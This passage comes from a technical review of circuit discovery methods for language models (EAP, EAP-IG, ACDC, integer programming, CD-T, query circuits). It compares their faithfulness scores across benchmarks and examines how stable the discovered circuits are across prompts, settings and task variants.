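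CPR on ARC Challenge also changes sharply between test sets. EAP-IG with blended inputs scores 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, barely above random circuits. The scores for EAP and the activation version of EAP-IG fall similarly, although their CMD hardly changes. Ranking methods by CPR on this task would be unwise until someone explains the difference.

Mueller and colleagues also tested a learned mask, uniform gradient sampling, on the two smallest models. Its CMD on IOI was 0.03 for both, about the same as EAP-IG's, and its CPR was 0.97 for one and 0.98 for the other. A CPR close to 1 is expected from a method that trains its circuits to match the model instead of outperforming it. On the larger models, the method needed more memory than an 80 GB GPU has, so the benchmark has no results for it there.

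The choice of ablation during the search made a large difference too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with average activations. However, the evaluation also uses corrupted prompts, so methods that search with them have an advantage.

A method that does well on one model can do poorly on another. A third team in the competition scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues report that this method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, level with the best, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not far from random.

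### Choosing edges once they have scores

Most research has tried to improve the scores used to build circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed only the method for turning them into a circuit.

Take a model with two routes from input to output, one through component A and one through B, and a budget of two edges:

| Edge | Score |
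|---|---|
| Input → A | 10 |
| A → output | 1 |
| Input → B | 2 |
| B → output | 3 |

Plain top-n selection keeps the two highest-scoring edges, input → A and B → output. These edges don't connect, so no information flows from the input to the output.

Greedy search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node it has already included. It first takes B → output, with a score of 3. It then takes input → B (2) over A → output (1), which completes a route with a total score of 5. The search never reaches the edge worth 10, because that edge lies behind A → output, which scores only 1.

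Integer linear programming selects all the edges together. It gives each edge a variable that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, then finds the values that maximise the total score. The circuit must stay within its budget, contain the input and the output, and include at least one incoming and one outgoing edge for every other node it uses. Here the solution is the route through A, with a total score of 11.

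Mueller and colleagues write that they used top-n wherever it worked well and needed greedy search for only one method. Nikankin and colleagues, however, describe greedy search as the benchmark's rule and use it as their baseline.

They added two further rules. The first reserves a share of the budget for positive edges and fills the rest by absolute score, because ranking by absolute score alone can admit too many edges that hurt performance. The second is a bootstrap filter. It draws 10 new datasets from the training prompts, sampling with replacement, and scores every edge on each. It then computes

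mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the 10 scores) / √10

and keeps the edge only if this whole interval lies beyond a threshold on one side of zero. The filter is more lenient than the usual 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the mean score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. Running more bootstrap samples would narrow it further without adding any data.

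The researchers tried these rules on six combinations of model and task. On the validation prompts, the bootstrap filter alone raised CPR in all six compared with greedy search, but it worsened CMD in four. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Combining the fixed share of positive edges with greedy search improved CMD in three of the six. The best share varied between settings, so users would have to tune it for each one.

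The methods chosen for the test prompts were integer programming with a fixed positive share for CMD and integer programming with the bootstrap filter for CPR. Each beat greedy search in four of six settings. The four gains in CMD were all below 0.003, while one loss was 0.010. In the competition, a combination of all three rules matched the best methods on most tasks, but its CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Integer programming also becomes slow as the number of edges grows.

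### What the selection results imply about scores

The bootstrap filter started from the observation that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. When Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on 10 different samples, the sign varied for 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. Both percentages exclude edges with an average score of practically zero.

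An unstable sign could be noise in the estimate, or the edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, in which case an average score describes neither kind of prompt. The researchers lean towards noise, but the filter's effect on CMD is some evidence for the second explanation. If unstable edges were only noise, removing them should not have made the circuits match the model so much less closely in four settings. The filter may also have removed weak edges that the model does use, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from this experiment.

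In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were barely more faithful. On the validation prompts, their CPR was lower in four of the six settings.

A higher total score doesn't necessarily mean a higher CPR, so either the scores don't measure how much each edge adds to the logit difference, or these amounts don't add up, or both. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are still far from the edges' true importance and that better selection might help more if the scores were better.

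I think interactions between edges are at least as likely an explanation. With redundant inputs, as in the earlier example of y = max(a, b), no rule for adding up single-edge effects can recover the effect of removing both. Mueller and colleagues found a result in a real model that fits this explanation. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, circuits built from exact patching of each edge had a CMD of 0.49, while circuits from EAP, which only approximates those effects, had 0.15. The comparison isn't clean because they ran exact patching, which is very slow, on fewer examples.

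Adding up absolute scores is even harder to justify for CMD. If two edges have effects of +3 and −3, together they leave the output unchanged, but their absolute scores add up to 6. Maximising that sum favours edges with large effects without requiring the effects to balance as they do in the full model.

### Four methods at the same circuit size

MIB's published baselines don't include ACDC, but Geng and colleagues compared it with EAP, EAP-IG and a learned edge mask on 14 tasks. Four of the tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym) use language models with published circuits. In Acronym, GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym. The other ten tasks use small transformers from InterpBench, a collection of models with known circuits.

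Each method was run 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and every circuit was cut to exactly the size of the reference circuit. This avoids the common problem of one method looking more faithful because it kept more edges. The table shows the average percentage of unseen prompts on which the circuit, tested with resampling ablation, gave the same answer as the full model, except on Greater-Than, where any year later than the given one counted as correct. The last row gives the lowest and highest task averages.

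| Task | Reference circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| InterpBench (10 tasks) | 97.3–100 | 25.8–99.7 | 99.7–100 | 96.6–99.4 | 93.9–100 |

EAP-IG had the highest average on 11 of the 14 tasks. Both EAP-IG and ACDC stayed within five points of the reference circuit on every task. EAP did well on most tasks but fell to 25.8% on one InterpBench task and 59.1% on another, and a user could not have detected either drop from EAP's scores. Docstring is a poor test of all the methods, because even the published circuit agrees with the model only about a third of the time.

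The learned mask seems not to have finished training on Acronym. The researchers allowed 30 minutes and at most 300 updates per run, whereas the original Edge Pruning uses 3,000 steps. All 30 runs on Acronym stopped at the update limit before the time ran out. They produced 30 different circuits, while each of the other methods produced four to six. The researchers also set the circuit size only after training, by keeping the components with the highest mask values, which can break up a set of components that the training had balanced against each other.

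The limits may also have worsened ACDC's results, since it took hours on GPT-2 small in the comparison with Edge Pruning. EAP-IG, by contrast, was given 30 gradient steps instead of the usual five. The table is a fair guide to what each method can find in half an hour, but less so to what it could find with more time.

### Methods outside these comparisons

Many newer methods are missing from both comparisons. One is contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues presented in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). CD-T uses no gradients and instead splits a component's activation into a relevant part, usually its deviation from the average, and an irrelevant part. It then tracks both through the later layers to measure how much of the relevant part reaches the output.

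Linear layers can process the relevant and irrelevant parts of a signal separately. Attention is harder to split because it multiplies signals together. If a query and a key are each the sum of a relevant and an irrelevant part, their product has four terms, and CD-T counts only relevant × relevant as relevant. If all four parts equal 1, the product is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4, and CD-T counts 1 of that 4 as relevant. But removing the relevant parts would lower the product from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. The terms add up exactly to the full product, and the researchers describe the method as free of approximations, but the mixed terms could just as well have been counted as relevant.

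On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, Hsu and colleagues found that CD-T ranked the attention heads in the published circuits above other heads about 97% of the time on average. It beat ACDC and EAP, and it ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. It also matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than either method needed. Agreement with published circuits is a weak test, for the reasons given earlier, and the comparison left out EAP-IG.

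*CircuitKIT*, a software library, could make such gaps easier to fill. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It lets users run 13 discovery methods through one interface and stores the results in one format. The researchers have tested six of the methods, including EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and CD-T, on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but have validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2.

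*CircuitKIT* runs six checks on a circuit instead of reporting one faithfulness score. Two measure faithfulness under different kinds of ablation. The others test whether the circuit recurs on new samples of data, survives rewording of the prompts, beats random circuits of the same size, and works on a related task. The library can also generate corrupted prompts from a user's own data. It discards pairs whose lengths don't match, because gradient methods subtract the two prompts' activations position by position, and an extra word would make the differences meaningless.

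### Models with known circuits

All the scores above compare a circuit's output with the model's. To check whether a method has found the right components, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr provides one by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. The two tiny transformers on which ACDC and Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuit were built this way. InterpBench instead trains small transformers to solve a task with particular components doing particular jobs. These models are closer to ordinary ones because their weights come from training.

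Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for IOI, with six layers of four heads each, and measured how often a method scores an edge in the circuit higher than an edge outside it. Guessing would be right half the time. EAP-IG with blended activations was right 81% of the time, the learned mask 74%, EAP 73% and EAP-IG with blended inputs 71%. Exact patching was right only 28% of the time, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others. This test rewards completeness, which the faithfulness tests can't, because a method loses points for every true edge it ranks low. But it covers a single small model, and random scores were right 44% of the time instead of 50%, so differences of a few points mean little.

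A circuit found by a discovery method can also match the full model's answers better than the known circuit does. In one of the InterpBench tasks that Geng and colleagues used, the known circuit agreed with the full model on 97.3% of answers and EAP-IG's circuits on 99.8%. Because EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as the known circuit, they must have replaced some of its edges with others. High agreement on InterpBench therefore doesn't show that a method has recovered the known circuit.

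Even the size of a known circuit depends on which edges one counts. InterpBench specifies which nodes belong to the circuit, but Geng and colleagues needed a list of edges. For one task, InterpBench lists 30 edges. Running only those edges could lose signals that the nodes normally send elsewhere, so the researchers kept every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit, for a total of 587. A method that found only the 30 listed edges would look very incomplete against the longer list.

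Success on models whose designers chose the mechanism in advance doesn't guarantee success on language models trained on text, which may spread a task over many overlapping components. For example, EAP-IG had the highest agreement on all ten InterpBench tasks, but on only one of the four tasks with published circuits, IOI.

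## What happens to a circuit when the prompts change

Geng and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same task can return different circuits. Circuits can differ far more when the prompts change, which has two possible explanations. The discovery method may be noisy, picking different edges for different sets of prompts even though the model works the same way on all of them. Or the model may have several mechanisms for what people call one task, and so use different circuits for different prompts.

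### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. For one edge e and one clean prompt x with a corrupted partner x′, the edge's effect is

effect(e, x) = (output on x when e carries its signal from x′) − (output on x)

Patching a given edge on a given pair of prompts has the same effect on an output measure, such as the logit difference, every time, so there is no uncertainty yet. But a circuit for a whole task should depend on the edge's average effect over every prompt that counts as an example of the task. Researchers can only average over the prompts they have, and methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) also replace each exact effect with a gradient estimate. Researchers then keep the edges whose averages pass a cut-off.

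Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. An edge's effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean, so the gradient adds noise to the existing variation.

Variation between prompts has little effect on a circuit if the sample is large, because the average scores are then stable. The edges most likely to change are those close to the cut-off. Suppose edges A and B have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit can include only one of them. If each score's standard deviation is half its mean and the two scores vary independently, B will have the higher average in about 23% of samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviations equal the means, this rises to about 36%. With 10,000 prompts, B would almost never have the higher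 average.

Swapping a few edges lowers the Jaccard index considerably. If two circuits of ten edges each have eight in common, they share 8 of 12 distinct edges, for an index of 0.67.

### New samples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues measured how much real circuits change by running EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model trained further to follow instructions (Instruct). They changed the prompts in three ways: bootstrap resampling (drawing from the original prompts with replacement), generating new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrasing. Each table cell gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, then the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers).

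| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
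| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | Not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | Not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | Not tested |

The average index was 0.56 with bootstrap resampling, 0.79 with new prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. The average errors were 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively. Paraphrasing has the lowest average error partly because its average leaves out subject–verb agreement, where the Llama circuits have very high errors. On the five combinations with results for all three, the errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15.

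On IOI in Llama, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples but only 0.15 with new prompts. The researchers suggest that sampling noise changes individual edges while the general mechanism survives a change of prompts. But a bootstrap sample should imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Something besides the resampling probably differed, such as the size or source of the datasets.

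Many of the Llama circuits also don't work. A circuit with an error of 0.80 disagrees with the model on four prompts out of five, and instability among such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that can do the task. IOI in GPT-2 small is a fairer test, where the bootstrap circuits had an error of 0.11 and an index of 0.67. For circuits of 20 edges, about the usual size on this task, that index means two circuits share 16 edges and each has four that the other lacks.

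Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Agreement in GPT-2 small is the only combination in the table that passes, probably because its circuit is a single edge, which the search returned on this task with nearly every setting they tried.

### Changing the settings

Changing the settings can alter the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues varied how they estimated effects, whether they summed scores over prompts or took the median, and which replacement signal they used. They then compared each circuit with a median circuit from the same set.

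On Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, one index was only 0.086. That circuit had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the median circuit had contained all 10 edges. On IOI in the ordinary Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 448 edges and an index of 0.016, although the sizes imply that it contained all seven edges of the median circuit. Differences in size don't explain every low index. On IOI in Llama Instruct, a circuit of nine edges and a median circuit of six shared only one edge.

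In that last experiment, five of the seven settings produced circuits with the same error, 0.69, even though the circuits ranged from 3 to 12 edges. They may have been too small for their output to differ much from an empty circuit's. If so, the differences in their edges don't matter to the behaviour.

The researchers also varied several settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%). But only 94 of those edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%.

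The strength of the corruption also matters. In another test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings instead of changing words. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap was most erratic at an intermediate strength. Mild and severe noise test different things about the model, so we should expect some change. Certification and bootstrap filtering, described in earlier sections, discard components whose selection or sign depends on the sample, but they can't identify the cause of that dependence.

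### Components and neurons

How stable a circuit looks across prompts also depends on the type of unit it is made of. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. Each circuit consisted of the top 10% of units for that prompt, and they measured the share of those units that also appeared in at least half of the task's other circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. Even 3.9% is above chance, because almost no unit would appear in half of the circuits if each were a random 10% of units.

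The same heads and layers recur across prompts largely because they recur in every task. Ablating a task's own circuit of these components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. A researcher can therefore get a stable circuit by using large units such as heads and layers, but it may contain little that is specific to the behaviour.

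Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Rare and common words

Two circuits with a low index may still work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same.

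Each of their prompts has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should then copy the target. Four conditions each use words from a single frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the training data of Pythia, a family of models whose data is public. A fifth condition mixes the bands in natural proportions. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts for each condition in five models, which gave 75 circuits. They then tested each circuit on its own condition and on the other four.

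| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band share almost as few edges as circuits from different bands. If the researchers had found only one circuit per band, the model would have seemed to use a different mechanism for each. The gap between the two Jaccard columns is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does have an effect, but that effect is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. The accuracies also hardly differ.

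The averages don't show one exception in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words had more edges and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands. However, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

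Adding a band's own edges to the core of edges that all five conditions share raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the band itself.

This ratio is hard to interpret, and the accuracies of the complete circuits are better evidence. The researchers say the added edges were each found in only one condition, yet adding them closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. Elsewhere they report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. These results are hard to reconcile unless several bands share some of the added edges, and those edges would naturally help the other bands.

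### Keeping a component or only its selected edges

The result also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Suppose ACDC selects only the edge from head A to head B, but A also sends its output to C and D. Edge-level evaluation gives B the clean signal from A and gives C and D the corrupted one. Source-level evaluation gives all three the clean signal, because A is the source of at least one selected edge. Under source-level evaluation, a circuit with just one edge from every component would therefore run the same as the full network.

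Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the edge and source levels on the core that all five conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, the core got about 12% of prompts right at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and grew with model size.

At the source level, the shared core looks like nearly the whole mechanism, and the edges that vary between searches look unnecessary. But at the edge level, the core fails badly in the largest model. It needs more edges, and different searches can supply different ones. Source-level evaluation can't reveal this because it can't distinguish circuits that have the same source components but different connections.

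Keeping only the edges that every search selects is a poor way to find the shared mechanism, because each search may find a different route for part of the computation, so few edges appear in all of them. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models. The researchers recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. Combining searches this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

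### Prompts on which a circuit fails

The copying task was designed to need only one mechanism. Other tasks may need more than one, and a circuit can have a good average score but still fail on some prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the published circuits for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than. It paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all one million pairs.

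For IOI, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt describes Sean giving a basketball to someone after going to the house with Tiffany. The model strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit gives that name a probability of less than one in a million and predicts "them" instead. For Docstring, the mean was 3.91 and the maximum was 12.07. Divergence was much lower for Greater-Than, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

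Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. They offer further evidence for this, but the ten pairs alone don't establish it, because three of the eight possible objects are romantic and four of the pairs use the same clean sentence. The cause could instead be gender, since in all ten pairs the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names.

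This test is also harder than the one the circuits were designed for. In the original datasets, an IOI prompt and its corrupted version mention the same place and object, while here both could change. With the original pairing, the average divergence was lower, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. Rare failures like these could occur because the model uses several mechanisms, or because it uses one and the circuit is missing a few of its edges.

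### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed mechanisms by combining addition problems with prompts for entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. They ran EAP-IG on the combined set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows the faithfulness of this circuit and of circuits from each task alone.

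| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, so the model evidently needs different edges for each. But the search on mixed prompts returned one circuit that scores at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. A researcher who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect a mixture.

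Averaging edge scores across tasks can leave out an edge that the tasks share. Suppose one edge scores 10 on addition and 0 on entity binding, another scores 0 and 8, and a third scores 3 on both. In an even mixture, their averages are 5, 4 and 3. If we keep only the two edges with the highest averages, the circuit contains one edge from each task and omits the only edge the tasks share.

The edges of the real mixed circuit show the same pattern. 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It is just as faithful on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit was dispensable. A limit of 5% allows roughly 50,000 edges in this model, which leaves plenty of room for a second task.

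### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues examined the more important question of whether a single task can also involve a mixture of circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, sentence structure or kind of words. The IOI variants, for example, included prompts with three people, a passive verb, or letters instead of names. The researchers found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on comparable variants of the same task.

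| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. However, 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task.

The researchers counted a failure when a circuit's shortfall exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. That estimate leaves out noise in the search itself. A second circuit found using new prompts of the same variant might also have fallen short, and the comparison doesn't show how often that would happen.

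Noise is a less plausible explanation for the clearest results. One group of entity-binding prompts varied only the position of the requested object in a list of eight. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Overlap and transfer between circuits both fell steadily as the positions moved further apart, a pattern that search noise alone should not produce.

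Overlap predicted transfer poorly here too. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither direction.

### Grouping prompts before the search

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues sort the prompts into groups first and then find a circuit for each group. Their procedure does not use task or variant labels to assign the prompts:

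1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress each pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts split into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from each group worked on prompts from that group's task and failed on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups of the same prompts all worked on both tasks.

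Clustering is less dependable within a task. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. Clustering mostly put the two variants in these pairs in different groups, but the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four of the seven. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

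The user also has to know how many groups to look for. A statistical criterion produced too many groups within a task, so the researchers used the number of known variants instead. That number won't be known for an unfamiliar dataset. The sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small fell into three groups even though the circuits for that task's variants all transferred to one another, so a separate group doesn't imply a separate mechanism. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses for further tests. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do with groups that nobody can describe.

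### One circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, avoid the average altogether and look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. The usual faithfulness ratio is unreliable here, because the model may do almost as well on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one, which makes the denominator tiny. They use this score instead:

score = 1 − min( |m(model) − m(circuit)| / |m(model) − m(corrupted)|, 1 )

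The score is 1 if the circuit matches the model's result exactly and 0 if it misses by at least as much as the corrupted prompt does. In one of the paper's examples, m is −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual ratio is then about 2.2, while the new score is 0.

Finding a circuit is harder than scoring one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,000 edges per circuit, EAP-IG circuits found from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit found from the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the low recovery to noisy gradients and to the method not accounting for interactions between edges. Averaging over many prompts lowers the score of an edge that scores high only occasionally.

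When the circuit found from a prompt fails, a circuit found from a paraphrase of that prompt can succeed. One method therefore finds a circuit for the prompt and for each of nine paraphrases, tests all ten on the original prompt and keeps the best. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, this method's circuits reached an average score of about 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed 51.7% of the edges to reach the same score.

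Choosing the best of ten circuits by a score and then reporting that score makes the result look better than it is. A circuit only has to match one number on one prompt, so some will match it by luck, and adding paraphrases can only raise the best score. Two checks suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. In one IOI example, each circuit had 500 edges, and the same 66 appeared in all of them, including the circuit for the whole task. Wu and Barez also used the circuits to find gender-related features in 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small was strongly biased. Removing the features found in the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit.

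For IOI, the "paraphrases" were other IOI prompts with different names. If a circuit found on one of these explains the model's answer to the original prompt better than the original prompt's own circuit does, the two circuits are more likely to differ because of noise than because the model uses separate mechanisms. But averaging the scores over all ten prompts did no better than using the original prompt alone, which is surprising if noise is the only problem. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only to the original prompt.

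### Noise or several mechanisms

Researchers can separate the two explanations by repeating the search on similar prompts and testing every circuit on the other kinds of prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that this approach can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model has to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it memorised in training. Before searching for circuits, they confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLP layers.

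In the control, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The word-frequency circuits did not fail to transfer in this way, so the lack of a clear functional difference between them is not just a weakness of the test. But the control is an easy case, because its two mechanisms use different kinds of component.

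Méloux and colleagues' experiments mainly support the first explanation, noise. When the model and prompts stay the same and only the settings change, the difference must come from the method. Their exact effects are harder to interpret. An edge's effect can vary between prompts because the model uses the edge differently or because the model is more confident on some prompts. If greater confidence doubled every edge's effect, the ranking of edges would stay the same.

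Rai and colleagues give the best evidence for several mechanisms, especially in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction and the steady decline across list positions. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are weaker evidence, because Bayat Makou and colleagues saw the same pattern on a task that needs only one mechanism. In their test of Pythia-1.4B, transfer was 92% in one direction and 72% in the other.

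A third possibility is that the model has several routes that each work on the same prompts, and the search picks one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Looking for distinct circuits on identical prompts is a more direct test.

Whether a model uses one mechanism across different prompts may also depend on the task. Copying a repeated sequence seems to use one mechanism in both studies. Circuits for different word frequencies were largely interchangeable in the Pythia models, and circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants in Rai and colleagues' three models. Combining several searches should therefore give a better circuit for copying, but for entity binding it could merge mechanisms that are separate in the model.

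## Different circuits that explain the same behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues penalised the search for reusing edges in order to find different circuits that work on the same prompts. They argue that a single behaviour has many different circuits, so researchers should stop speaking of "the" circuit for a task.

### Searching again with a penalty

The search uses DiscoGP, the mask-training method that sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Chen and colleagues train one mask in the usual way, which gives a circuit R. They then train another with an extra term in the loss:

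overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × sum over edges in R of the probability that the edge is on

The other terms still favour correct answers and small circuits, and still push the rest of the model towards chance-level accuracy. The new mask can reuse an edge from R only if the edge improves those terms by more than the penalty for reusing it.

Two circuits found for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small both rank the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they share 96. Together they contain 2,351 different edges, so their Jaccard index, the fraction of those edges that are in both circuits, is 96 / 2,351, or 4.1%.

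This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the researchers describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 32,491 edges, would share about 46 edges and have an index of 1.9%. The overlap is still low for this method. In a separate series of searches, the first two circuits had an index of 12.9% despite the penalty. Without the penalty, two circuits trained from different random starting points had an index of 18.5%.

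The circuits overlap far more in their nodes than in their connections. Each contains about 70% of the model's nodes, and the Jaccard index for nodes is 64%. Random sets of nodes this large would have an index of about 54%, so the overlap is only weak evidence about whether the circuits work alike.

On eight other tasks, seven of them tests of grammar, the researchers again found pairs of circuits with little overlap. The Jaccard index ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

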